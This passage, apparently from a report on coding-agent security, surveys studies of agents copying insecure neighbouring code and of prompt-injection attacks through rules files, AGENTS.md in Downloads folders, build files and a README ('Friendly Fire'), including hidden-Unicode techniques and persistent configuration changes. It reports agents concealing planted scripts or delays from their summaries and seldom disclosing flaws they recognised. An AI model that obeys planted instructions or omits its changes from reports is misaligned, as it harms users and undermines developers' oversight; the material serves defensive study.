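The request to follow the existing style strengthened the influence of the surrounding code, whether that code was secure or insecure. In the web tasks, GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbouring code doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points, while secure neighbouring code helped all three agents more than it had without the request. In the C and C++ tasks, the gaps grew to between 39 and 55 points. Many projects' instruction files contain conventions of this kind, which look harmless because they don't mention security. The researchers tested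 the request only in the prompt, and agents may follow it less reliably in an instruction file.

In the web tasks, the warning about bugs brought Opus 5 back to its standalone score and reduced GLM 5.3's loss, but did not change GPT-5.6 Sol's loss compared with the plain prompt. All three agents also benefited less from secure neighbours with the warning than with the request to follow the style.

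This loss of benefit makes sense if the warning mainly makes agents rely less on existing code. To keep only the good examples, an agent would have to judge each one, such as by noticing that the MyEID function lacks a bounds check. An agent that copies less will copy fewer flaws, but also fewer protections that it might not have thought of itself.

The general security request, by contrast, substantially improved all three agents' results in the web tasks, even when they had no neighbours. Secure neighbours then added little, perhaps because the agents were already using the protections those neighbours contained. Insecure neighbours still lowered every agent's score when the prompt also asked it to follow the style.

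In the C and C++ tasks, the security request raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 91.0% to 100% in the secure context and from 42.0% to 68.0% in the insecure one. The request narrowed the gap between the two contexts more than the warning did for GLM 5.3 and both Claude models, while the warning narrowed it more for the two OpenAI models. With one of these additions, the gaps were still between 11 and 32 points.

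### Agents often recognise the flaw afterwards

The agents might have copied the flaws because they didn't know the code was dangerous. To test this, the researchers returned to the vulnerable C and C++ code that GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had written in the insecure context. In one continuation of the session, they asked the agent to review its code for bugs, and in a separate one, they asked why it had written the code that way. They classified the answers by hand.

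| Answer | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the specific flaw | 69.7% | 64.2% | 75.8% |
| Said it had followed similar vulnerable code | 75.8% | 75.0% | 78.8% |

When asked to look for the flaw, the agents identified it in 69.9% of cases on average, but they rarely mentioned it unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about the flaw in the final message of 11.8% of its vulnerable runs and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

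Sun and colleagues conclude that the agents put consistency with the project ahead of what they know about security, and recommend a separate review after the code is written. Such a review would probably catch many copied flaws. But the researchers only asked about code they already knew to be vulnerable, so the results don't show how often an agent would report bugs in sound code. A developer who gets many false alarms may stop reading the reviews.

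The agents' explanations are weaker evidence than the controlled comparison, because a language model can give a plausible reason for its output that has little to do with how it produced that output. Here the explanations are consistent with the comparison, in which changing the related code changed the result. The comparison would show an influence even without the explanations.

### Limits of the experiment

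The C and C++ results cover only memory-handling errors, at 20 places in five projects. Each pair of contexts consists of a real project and a version that the researchers edited by hand. The web projects are synthetic, and their neighbouring code is unusually uniform, since the fully insecure versions lack every protection that the researchers could remove. Most real projects would probably have a mix of protected and unprotected code.

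The public projects may also have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source code in half of its C and C++ runs, although it had no network access, and GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering the original code in its reasoning in 64.0% of runs. Memory could have raised or lowered the overall scores, but it is less likely to explain the gaps between the two contexts, because each agent had the same task and the same chance to remember the original in both. Training can also spread flawed code between models, though more slowly, as a later section explains.

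No developer reviewed the agents' work before the tests. In practice, a reviewer or an automatic security scanner might catch some of the flaws. Sun and colleagues also did not study attackers who plant vulnerable examples on purpose, though they note that such an attack would use the same mechanism.

### From one copy to many

Sun and colleagues warn that this copying could reinforce itself, because each vulnerable function that a project accepts becomes another example. One careless contributor could therefore lower the standard of code written by later, more capable agents. Their experiment shows that agents copy vulnerabilities from existing code, but not how security changes when they do so many times in succession.

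GPT-5.6 Sol's figures allow a rough estimate of how existing vulnerabilities affect the code an agent adds. The estimate assumes that the agent keeps adding functions like those in the C and C++ tasks, that nobody repairs anything, that every failed run counts as a vulnerable function, and that the two contexts are wholly secure and wholly insecure. Under these assumptions, the agent writes a vulnerable function 9% of the time in a secure project and 58% of the time in an insecure one. If the risk rises linearly between these values, the chance that the next function is vulnerable is 0.09 + 0.49*x*, where *x* is the share of similar functions in the project that are vulnerable.

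The share stops changing when it equals that chance, at *x* = 0.09 ÷ 0.51, or about 18%. A secure project would get worse until it reached this level, but an insecure one would gradually improve, because the agent sometimes writes secure code even among bad examples. The number of vulnerable functions would keep growing in both projects.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of a straight line. If a single vulnerable example were enough to produce the higher rate, the share would approach 58%. The experiment compared only the two contexts, so it can't show which pattern is closer to the truth.

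Copies also make repairs harder. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents' pull requests often duplicate logic already in the project, and that reviewers respond to these pull requests positively or neutrally. If the original contains a bug, a developer may fix it there and miss the copy, which later agents could still use as an example.

### What happens when agents build on their own work

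Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, followed agents through 100 sequences of three consecutive changes, built from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, each agent did the same task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Every task ran in a fresh session, so information passed from one task to the next only through the repository.

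The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code than from the developers'. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. When the researchers also required all tests from earlier changes to pass, the agents solved 33.6% of tasks starting from the developers' code and 19.6% starting from their own.

Most of this loss came from bugs already in the code. In 68% of the later tasks, the agent's own code was already failing tests from earlier changes when the task began. Only 1.9% of these tasks ended with every test passing. In one project, an agent wrote faulty code for splitting text into lines, reused the same logic in the next task, and failed that task as well. The agent had solved that task when it started from the developers' code.

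Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage in building on the agents' code when it had passed all the earlier tests. This is reassuring for ordinary maintenance but less so for security, because the insecure neighbouring code in Sun and colleagues' web tasks also passed all its functionality tests. A missing bounds check causes no failure until someone supplies a path that is too long, so a project can pass its usual tests at every step while vulnerable code spreads through it.

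Quality can also decline in ways that tests don't measure. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models start programs from nothing and extend them through 196 stages across 36 problems. One of its measures, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of separate paths through the function) above 10. Each function contributes its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. If a program has one function with complexity 5 and 25 lines, and another with complexity 20 and 100 lines, they contribute 25 and 200, so its erosion is 200 ÷ 225, or 89%.

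Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs and in 53% of the 473 open-source projects used for comparison. The comparison is uneven because the agents were building new programs in a few large steps, while the open-source projects were often mature. Prompts that asked for cleaner code made the code better at the start but mostly didn't slow its decline. With one such prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

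Messy code doesn't necessarily make the next agent fail. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi (2026) compared clean and messy versions of the same projects in 660 runs of Claude Code. The pass rate didn't change, but agents working on clean code used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and revisited files 34% less often. Trivedi works for SonarSource, which sells code-quality tools and so has a commercial interest in finding that clean code matters. An agent can still work out what untidy code does, whereas a vulnerable function may look tidy.

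The studies that measured security over many rounds used a simpler setting, in which a model repeatedly revises one program. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) reported that vulnerabilities accumulated over ten rounds, and faster in later rounds. Models often introduced new flaws while fixing obvious ones, even when the prompt asked for better security. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran 96 chains of revisions with GPT-4o and found a degradation rate of 28.6% even when the prompts explicitly asked for stronger security.

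Those results show that a model's repeated changes can make a program less secure, but GPT-4o is an old model, and revising one program differs from copying from a neighbouring function. A direct test would repeat Sun and colleagues' comparison for many rounds, adding each accepted output to the repository before the next task. It would also need versions with human review and with regular repairs, because both affect how many flawed examples remain for the next agent to copy.

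## Hidden instructions in rules files

Nobody planted the flaws that Sun and colleagues' agents copied from the C and C++ projects. But an attacker who can add text to an instruction file can choose what harm agents do, because the harness loads that text for every agent that works in the folder. Cursor calls its instruction files rules files, and much of the security research uses that name.

In March 2025, the company Pillar Security showed that an attacker could make instructions in a rules file invisible to people. Karliner (2025) named the technique the Rules File Backdoor in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*.

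### Text that only the model reads

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character so that computers can store text, includes some characters with no visible shape. A zero-width joiner links its neighbours, for example to combine several emoji into one picture of a family. Bidirectional markers set the reading direction in text that mixes Arabic or Hebrew with English. Tag characters match the letters, digits and punctuation of English one for one, and most programs display nothing for them.

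An attacker can write an instruction in characters like these and place it between ordinary lines. A person who opens the file sees only advice about code style, but the harness sends the model the stored text, and the model can often read the hidden letters as if they were normal ones. Karliner found that GitHub's pull request approval pages didn't show the characters either, so a reviewer could read every visible line and still approve the attack.

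### What Cursor and Copilot did

Pillar's researchers wrote a Cursor rules file that looked like harmless guidance on HTML, then asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page. The agent wrote the page and added a script loaded from a site the attacker controls, which would run in the browser of anyone who opened the page. The researchers also recorded the same attack in GitHub Copilot.

Cursor's reply to the developer did not mention the script. Karliner attributes this to the hidden text, which told the agent to leave the change out of its answers. The text also used a story in which the script was a security requirement, to get past the model's training against harmful actions. The order not to mention the change helps an attacker because many developers learn what an agent did from its closing summary. An attacker may not always need such an order, since the agents in Sun and colleagues'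 experiment rarely mentioned the flaws they had copied.

Only the instruction was invisible, though. The script was an ordinary line in the new file, and a developer who read the page would have found it. Spotting such a line is easy in a short test page but harder in a change of several hundred lines. Karliner also describes less conspicuous possible results, such as weaker encryption, a login check with a loophole, or debugging code that sends passwords to the attacker. Pillar demonstrated that the attack could work but published no success rate, and Karliner describes no case of criminals using it.

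### How a poisoned file travels

Once a project accepts the file, the file affects the later sessions of everyone on the team. Forks, which are copies of a repository under another owner's account, normally include the rules file too, as do new projects that start from a poisoned template. Karliner also expects attackers to post "helpful" rules on developer forums and to offer them to popular projects in pull requests. The file spreads when people copy it, unlike the worms in a later section, which copy themselves. Deleting it from the original project leaves the existing copies in place.

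Developers share these files. One public collection of Cursor rules had more than 33,000 stars and 2,800 forks when *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used it for its experiments. Zarzycki's census found little word-for-word copying between popular projects, but it covered only AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files in the top folder. Stars don't show how many people installed a file, so neither the star count nor the census measures how far a poisoned file would spread.

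Attacks have already appeared in agent skills, a related kind of download. Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that developers install to teach an agent a task. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a scan by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 skills. Publishing a skill required only a Markdown file and a week-old GitHub account.

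### The vendors' first answers

Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and it maintained that position on 8 March after Pillar had sent more detail. GitHub received the report on 12 March and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

GitHub's answer is partly right, since anyone who reviews the suggestion can see the harmful code. It is weaker for the rules file itself, because even a careful reviewer could not have judged the file from its visible text. According to Karliner, GitHub began showing a warning on its website on 1 May 2025 when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning doesn't help a developer who copies a rules file from a forum straight into an editor.

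### An attack in plain text

An attack that became public in October 2026 needed no hidden characters. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the file was meant to make Codex install function-color, a malicious package from npm, the public library of JavaScript packages. Forever's software blocked the installation. npm has since removed the package, which belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years.

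VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) describes a 13 KB file that read like a team's engineering guidelines. Near the end was an instruction to install a package, presented as a tool setup step before the user's task. The file's length and dull tone seem to have been part of the method, because Codex refused a short request to install the same package.

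Nobody knows how the file got into the downloads folder, but Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, researchers at Forever, showed that a web page could have put it there. Chrome, Edge and Firefox save downloads there by default and only display a notification, while Brave asked for approval in the researchers' tests. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the researchers' demonstration page and received a harmless file.

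The attack works only if someone then starts an agent in Downloads. About half of Forever's customers had done so, and Claude Code had started there more than 1,300 times on their machines. These customers pay Forever to monitor their agents, so they may use agents more heavily than most developers.

### Changes that outlast the session

Weizman and Samet repeated the attack on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Whatever task the user gave it, Codex first changed its own settings and then installed the package. The researchers ran the real package once and otherwise used a harmless substitute that opened the calculator. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts.

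The change to the settings matters more than the single installation because Codex added an entry to the configuration file in the user's home directory, which applies to every project on the computer. Each later session started the attacker's command, even in folders that had never contained the planted file. Deleting AGENTS.md would not remove the entry.

Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to design a different attack. They used a CLAUDE.md file to ask the agent to send its requests through what looked like a company's internal server. The researchers controlled the server, and each request gave them the user's login token, which keeps the user signed in. They could use the token to take over the account. The server could also reply in place of the real model and send the agent commands to run.

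The attack reportedly succeeded against Claude Code in about 50% of tests, but accounts differ on what counted as success. Help Net Security counts tests in which Claude made the settings change, while VPNLab and Clubic count those in which the attacker's commands ran. In about a fifth of tests, the researchers got their commands to run within the first session by having Claude Code start a helper agent that immediately connected to their server. Neither Help Net Security nor VPNLab gives the number of attempts, so the precision of these rates is unclear.

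The only evidence of real use is one file on one computer, where the attack failed. All the success rates come from tests by a company that sells protection against such attacks. The researchers devised the Claude Code attack themselves, and nobody has reported criminals using it.

### How often poisoned rules files work

Liu and colleagues had run a much larger test in 2025. They took five rules files from the public collection, matched each with a suitable open-source project, and added an instruction to run a command an attacker might want. The 314 instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Some commands only listed information about the computer, while others created user accounts or searched for passwords. The researchers then asked Cursor or Copilot to refactor the project (reorganise its code without changing what it does).

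On the TypeScript project, which they used to compare products, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Editor | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The harness made a large difference. Gemini was more vulnerable than the other named model in Cursor but less vulnerable in Copilot, so testing a model in one product is a poor guide to its safety in another. When Cursor chose the model automatically, its rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects.

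Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command similar enough to the intended one, even if the command failed to finish. Two of the researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found that the automatic classification was 99.1% accurate and that 89.6% of the successful attacks had done everything the instruction asked. Each test ran only once, but differences as large as those in the table are unlikely to be due to chance.

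The editors ran commands without asking for approval, a setting that the researchers describe as common among developers. The rates therefore show what agents attempt when nobody reviews their commands. The tests also used models from mid-2025, and Copilot and Cursor have both changed since.

In a smaller test, the researchers took 20 of the attacks and varied the wording of the user's request and the attacker's text. Between 15 and 19 attacks succeeded with every version of the user's request, including one that asked only for a new README and did not mention the rules file. The attacker's wording had a much larger effect. The standard version presented the command as a compulsory first step, needed for debugging. Of two versions with less of this framing, one never succeeded and the other succeeded once. This fits Forever's finding that Codex refused a bare request but followed the same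 request inside a long document.

### How the user's task changes the risk

The request probably mattered so little in that test because a rules file enters the context whatever the user asks for. The request matters more when the attack sits in a file that the agent may or may not run. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted code in the build and test files of 20 real projects. If it ran, the code sent a secret they had placed on the machine to a simulated attacker's server. They tested Codex with GPT-5.4 in 1,920 runs, combining four tasks, four ways of wording the request, three sets of extra instructions for the agent and two ways of placing the code.

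The attack succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the tests, 24.9% for installing and building the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. Agents fixing a bug tend to read selectively and run less of the project, so they may never reach the planted code.

Agents were also less suspicious during test runs than during installation, although test runs were more dangerous. The researchers recorded an alert if the agent called the planted code suspicious, warned the user or refused to run it. In a comparison of two of the tasks, agents raised alerts in 30.9% of installations and 8.2% of test runs. The gap remained among agents that had read the planted file, of which 35.7% raised an alert during installation and 11.3% during testing.

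Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the agent's reason for reading the file. While installing one JavaScript project, Codex read the configuration file as something to check and noticed a suspicious command. While testing the same project, it treated a poisoned test file as part of the test setup, which the request to run the tests had in effect already approved, and kept fixing errors and rerunning the tests.

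To find realistic wordings, the researchers collected developers' prompts from social media and sorted them into 15 styles. The main experiment used a plain baseline and the three styles whose results differed most from the baseline in a preliminary test.

| Wording of the request | Attack succeeded | Agent raised an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.2% | 11.8% |
| Chatty and vague | 20.6% | 11.2% |
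| Very brief and indirect | 19.4% | 10.6% |
| Typing errors and vague | 26.2% | 8.1% |

Only the very brief style differed from the baseline by more than chance would easily explain. *Beyond the Payload* offers two contradictory explanations. The first is that a vague request makes the agent explore more widely and find the planted code, and the second is that it makes the agent do less. The second has better support, because alerts did not increase with the brief style, and in the example the researchers examined, the agent ran two test commands instead of six and stopped before it reached the planted code. A developer would gain little by writing vaguer requests, since the protection comes from the agent leaving work unfinished.

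Typing errors were associated with slightly more successful attacks and fewer alerts, but the difference could be due to chance. Because the researchers chose the most distinctive of 15 styles, ordinary variations in wording probably matter even less than the table suggests.

### Showing hidden characters

The simplest defence against the Rules File Backdoor is to reveal the invisible text. A scanner can flag characters that have no visible shape without having to understand the hidden instruction. Pillar offers such a scanner, and GitHub's warning serves the same purpose. Some false alarms are likely because emoji and several writing systems use these characters legitimately, but a long run of them in a file about code style is suspicious. A harness could also remove these characters before the model receives the file, as Claude Code already does with HTML comments in CLAUDE.md.

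This defence only restores the reviewer's chance to read what the model reads. The Downloads file would pass every such scan. People can also miss instructions in plain view. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports a test in which 15 people each read three README files and flagged anything unusual, but none of them identified the malicious instructions.

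### Asking for permission

A trust prompt should stop a stranger's repository from running commands as soon as someone opens it. Google Cloud describes an example of this danger, a malicious Cursor settings file that a Mandiant analyst verified and that led to the download of hidden code.

The prompt has sometimes failed even at this. In one version of Claude Code, a poisoned configuration file could run code before the trust prompt appeared, according to Liu and colleagues (2026). A more basic problem is that refusing makes the tool nearly useless. Weizman told Help Net Security that "everyone just hits 'Trust'" (*Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, 2026). Anthropic and Microsoft nevertheless both cited the prompt when they declined his reports of flaws in their built-in browsers.

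Trust also applies to a whole folder, even though its contents can change later. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in trusted folders, but Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there, and a website can later add a file to it. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found the same weakness in ordinary projects, where changed settings could load without a new approval. It recommends tying approval to the content that will run, as Codex does for hooks.

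Most projects edit their instruction files, so extending that rule to them would prompt developers after many routine updates. Developers might soon approve those prompts automatically too.

Programs that developers install can also write into a trusted folder. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious library wrote an AGENTS.md file while Codex was preparing a project. Codex then added a five-minute delay to the program and left it out of the pull request's summary. OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly increase the risk from a compromised library. That is fair for the computer where the library was installed, since the library could already run code there, but merging the pull request would carry the delay to people who had never installed the library.

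Harnesses can also ask the user before individual actions, which gives the user a later chance to stop an attack. Claude Code normally asks before the kind of settings change that Forever's researchers wanted. However, attackers can target the approval system itself. In Copilot, instructions hidden in source files could make the agent turn on automatic approval of commands. An agent without command-line access can still put the harmful command into source code, which the developer may later run. Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to mixing trusted instructions with untrusted files in the model's context.

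### Relying on the model to raise an alert

A model that recognises a malicious request could stop attacks that pass a character scan and arrive in a trusted folder. Models differ considerably in how well they do this. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was consistently the most resistant of the combinations Zhu and colleagues compared. Claude Code also did better than Codex in Forever's tests, though it faced a different attack.

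When Zhu and colleagues gave Codex explicit security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code, it raised more alerts, but the attack success rate did not fall significantly. Many of the alerts came while the harmful command was running or after it had finished. An alert at that point can still prompt the user to replace a stolen password, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

The researchers therefore recommend that the harness stop the run as soon as the model raises an alert, and that it check test and configuration files more strictly before running them. They did not test either measure, and they did not examine how many of the attacks a person would have stopped at an approval prompt.

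## How much authority an instruction left by an earlier agent should have

An agent can leave a harmful instruction by mistake. Suppose an agent is changing an online shop's database. The project has migration tests, which apply each change to a copy of the database and check that no data disappears. They fail because the developer's computer has no database server running, but the agent misreads the error. It adds "skip the migration tests, they are broken" to the project's AGENTS.md and commits the line with its other work. A colleague merges the pull request without reading that line.

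A month later, another developer asks an agent in session B to move customers' addresses into a separate table. The harness loads AGENTS.md, and the agent skips the tests. The agent's code copies only one address per customer, and the shop loses the rest.

Developers usually want an agent to follow the project's instruction file, as the agent in session B did. Whether it should have obeyed this line depends on how much authority the line had. At least four rules for deciding that are possible, and they lead to different behaviour in session B.

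| Rule | What the agent in session B does |
|---|---|
| The file has the authority of the owner who merged it | Skips the tests |
| The file is only information | Treats "they are broken" as a claim it can check |
| The file can set conventions but can't grant permissions or waive checks | Runs the tests or asks the user |
| A line's weight depends on who wrote and reviewed it | Looks up the line's history first |

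### What the published rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave, though OpenAI states that its released models do not yet fully reflect it. The October 2025 edition, which OpenAI has since revised, gives every instruction a level of authority. The document's own fixed rules rank highest, followed by OpenAI's system messages, instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, instructions from the user, and guidelines that context can override. The model's own messages, tool results and quoted text have "No Authority", so the model should treat any instructions in them as information unless an instruction with authority delegates authority to them.

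OpenAI applies this delegation to coding agents. When a user asks for a new feature, the agent should follow the guidance in the project's AGENTS.md file, its README and any code comments relevant to the task. It should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the agent should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state the assumption prominently in its final answer.

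The agent should also consider where the text came from. In OpenAI's example, an AGENTS.md file in the current folder deserves more trust than a `stuff.txt` file in a downloads folder. The example doesn't settle how much to trust an AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder, a case Forever Security found.

Codex's documentation ranks instruction files by location, so a line has the same rank whoever wrote it. The user's request in the current session outranks these files, according to a guide to AGENTS.md hosted by Mintlify. The developer in session B could therefore have had the tests run by asking, but would have thought to ask only if they knew about the line.

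Claude Code enforces settings but not CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* therefore advises organisations to block tools and commands in settings and to keep coding style and other behavioural guidance in CLAUDE.md.

One part of Anthropic's rules, on imports, takes authorship into account. A CLAUDE.md file can import other files. If a project's file imports one from outside the working folder, Claude Code first asks the user for approval, which Anthropic says protects users from "files other people commit to a shared project". Imports in the user's personal CLAUDE.md normally load without approval because Anthropic assumes the user wrote that file.

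Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes in general terms whose instructions the model should follow. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take them into account when working out what the user wants. If an agent passes on an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved the action. The email example doesn't settle how Claude should treat CLAUDE.md, because Claude Code delivers that file as a user message and users normally want Claude to follow it.

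The Model Spec gives the clearest guidance for session B, but it leaves the decision to the agent's judgement. An agent that saw only an instruction about testing could reasonably consider it intended and low risk, while one that connected the missing tests with the customers' addresses would ask first.

### How a guess becomes an instruction

In session A, the agent's conclusion about the tests had very little authority. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* lists the roles for text in the prompt, in decreasing priority, as system, developer, user and assistant. The model's own messages have the assistant role, so they come last. If the developer had asked for the tests in that session, the request would have outranked the agent's conclusion.

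Once the agent saved the conclusion to AGENTS.md, every later session received it as project guidance, with no sign of where it came from. Writing it down gave the agent's guess more authority, though the evidence for it had, if anything, become weaker, because the line left out the error message that a later agent could have used to find the real cause.

Repetition can make the guess look better supported. The agent in session B might write in its commit message that it skipped the migration tests because they are broken, and another agent might put the same advice in a guide for new contributors. An agent in session C would then find three texts that agree, although all three come from one misread error.

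Some saved lines deserve the higher rank, such as the earlier `pnpm` line, which recorded a developer's correction. The line about the migration tests was the agent's own inference, but nothing in the file distinguishes the two.

Claude Code only partly separates instructions written by users from those written by Claude. Anthropic's documentation lists "You" as the writer of CLAUDE.md and Claude as the writer of its private memory notes, but Claude also writes to CLAUDE.md through `/init` or when a user asks it to. Recent versions of Claude Code record when Claude last wrote to a memory note that has a metadata header, while a line in CLAUDE.md has no such record unless someone adds one.

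An agent could avoid much of the problem by recording what it observed instead of writing an instruction. A later agent that reads "The migration tests failed on 3 March with a database connection error" gets the same warning without an order to follow, and has a clue about what to check. Agents may not do this reliably, and the more general "skip the tests" is shorter and closer to the style of most instruction files.

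### The file as the owner's word

The simplest rule is that whoever merges a line adopts it as their own. Teams already treat code this way: a merged function runs, and the team that merged it is responsible for the result, whether a person typed it, an agent generated it or someone copied it from a forum. Applying the same rule to instructions makes responsibility clear and lets agents work without interruptions. Few developers would keep using an agent that asked them to confirm an instruction to run `pnpm test`.

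In return, reviewers would have to read each instruction as carefully as code that changes who can log in. One line about testing can affect every later session on the project. A wrong instruction causes no error, so the test suite won't catch a mistake that a reviewer misses. The line in the example even switches off part of that suite.

The rule fails when nobody reads the line, because Session B's agent would then obey a decision the owner never made. The colleague is still responsible for merging the pull request and can be blamed afterwards, but that gives the agent no evidence that the tests are broken.

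It also fails when the project's owner is a stranger. A developer who downloads an unfamiliar library and asks an agent to inspect it has not given the library's owner any authority over the developer's computer. Here the agent needs a rule that gives the owner's instructions less weight.

### The file as information

If the file is only information, instructions in the downloaded library have no authority over the agent. The rule also helps in session B, where the line contains an instruction to skip the tests and a claim that they are broken. An agent that had to judge the claim could run the tests once on a machine with a database server, see them pass, and propose deleting the line.

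But checking every line would waste much of the benefit of having the file. The opshin project warned agents that its full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, so they would not have to find out for themselves. Other lines can't be checked. A team's instruction to put new components in a certain folder is neither true nor false, so an agent can only follow it or ignore it.

In a more workable version, the agent treats the file as information about what the owner wants, and follows most lines because users generally want it to respect the project's conventions. In session B, however, the line is also evidence that the owner wants the tests skipped, so the agent could still skip them.

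Giving a text less authority in this way doesn't remove its influence. If an agent reads that the tests "are broken" and believes the claim, it has a reason to skip them, even if it recognises no instruction to do so. An attacker can exploit this by writing something the agent will find useful for its task.

### Friendly Fire: a suggestion in a README

Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, published such an attack on 8 July 2026. They call it Friendly Fire because the victim is using the agent for defence. The user asks a coding agent to test a library for security problems, and the agent runs the attacker's program during the test.

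The researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up places on a map. They added a malicious program, a script that started it, and a harmless file that appeared to be the program's source code. They edited the README, the project's introductory documentation, to recommend the script as a way to find security problems. Nothing in geopy's own code used the script or the program.

They then asked the agent to perform security testing on the folder. The agent explored the project, found the recommendation, inspected the files and judged them safe. It ran the script, and the attacker's program started on the user's machine. In some runs the agent skipped the script and started the program directly.

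The attack worked against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and against Codex with GPT-5.5. Milanov and Khlaaf designed it for Sonnet 4.6 and did not have to change it for the others. Both products ran in a mode that approves most of the agent's actions without asking the user, using a separate AI classifier to decide which actions can go ahead.

The harness doesn't load the README as an instruction file, and under the Model Spec its text would have no authority of its own when the agent opened it with a tool. Its advice was addressed to the project's contributors and did not mention agents. Yet the researchers report that disguising the program was not enough to get the agents to run it, and that they also needed the README passage.

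This doesn't prove that the models ignored the ranking. A request for security testing makes a passage about security testing relevant, and OpenAI allows an agent to follow relevant, low-risk instructions. The agents wrongly judged the risk to be low. The ranking gave little protection because the outcome depended on that judgement, which the attacker had prepared the files to influence.

An overt command can be less effective than a helpful suggestion. Milanov and Khlaaf describe a real case in which the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, added an instruction telling agents to delete the project's tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not.

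Noticing a problem did not always stop the agents from running the program either. In some runs Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original geopy, and in some Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both models ran it anyway. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether they saw any prompt injection in the project, neither found it.

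The researchers also succeeded with versions of the attack that used an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md. They suspect that agents treat these files more leniently than other untrusted text. But they report many successful attempts without a success rate, so we can't tell from their results whether CLAUDE.md was more effective than the README. Measuring the effect of rank would require placing the same text in each file and in the user's own message, then comparing how often agents act on it.

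Mozilla's 0DIN, which pays researchers for finding flaws in generative AI, had demonstrated a related attack on 25 June, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026). Claude Code hit an error while setting up an ordinary-looking project, followed the project's setup notes and ran a script. The script fetched the attacker's command from the internet, so the repository contained no malicious code.

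### The developers' side

Researchers staged both attacks as demonstrations and chose tasks that made the planted text relevant. The results show that an attack can succeed, but not how often one would succeed against a typical developer.

Friendly Fire also depended on the agent's approval mode. The Hacker News (2026) describes each setup as a standard installation with the autonomous mode switched on. In *The Friendly Fire Exploit* (2026), the blogger Daniel Vaughan argues that Codex's default settings would block the attack. If he is right, the people at risk are mainly those who chose more autonomy, although it is hard to use an agent to search a large library for flaws without that autonomy.

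Anthropic and OpenAI offer these modes as safer alternatives to running an agent with no restrictions. A classifier that stops some bad commands is better than none, and a developer who had to approve every command might turn off the approvals. Milanov and Khlaaf contacted both companies, although the companies' policies for reporting security flaws don't cover attacks of this kind.

A sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections that a program can reach, would limit the damage even when the agent is fooled. Milanov and Khlaaf reply that sandboxes have flaws too, citing two vulnerabilities disclosed in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. Their attack did not try to escape from a sandbox, so Friendly Fire is not evidence that a well-configured one fails.

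The researchers advise organisations with safety-critical operations not to let any agent that can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems read untrusted material. This would stop the attack, but it would rule out much of what developers use coding agents for, since most software depends on other people's libraries. The paper also opposes the US government's push to deploy AI for cyber defence, and Friendly Fire is its main evidence.

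### Conventions without permissions or waivers

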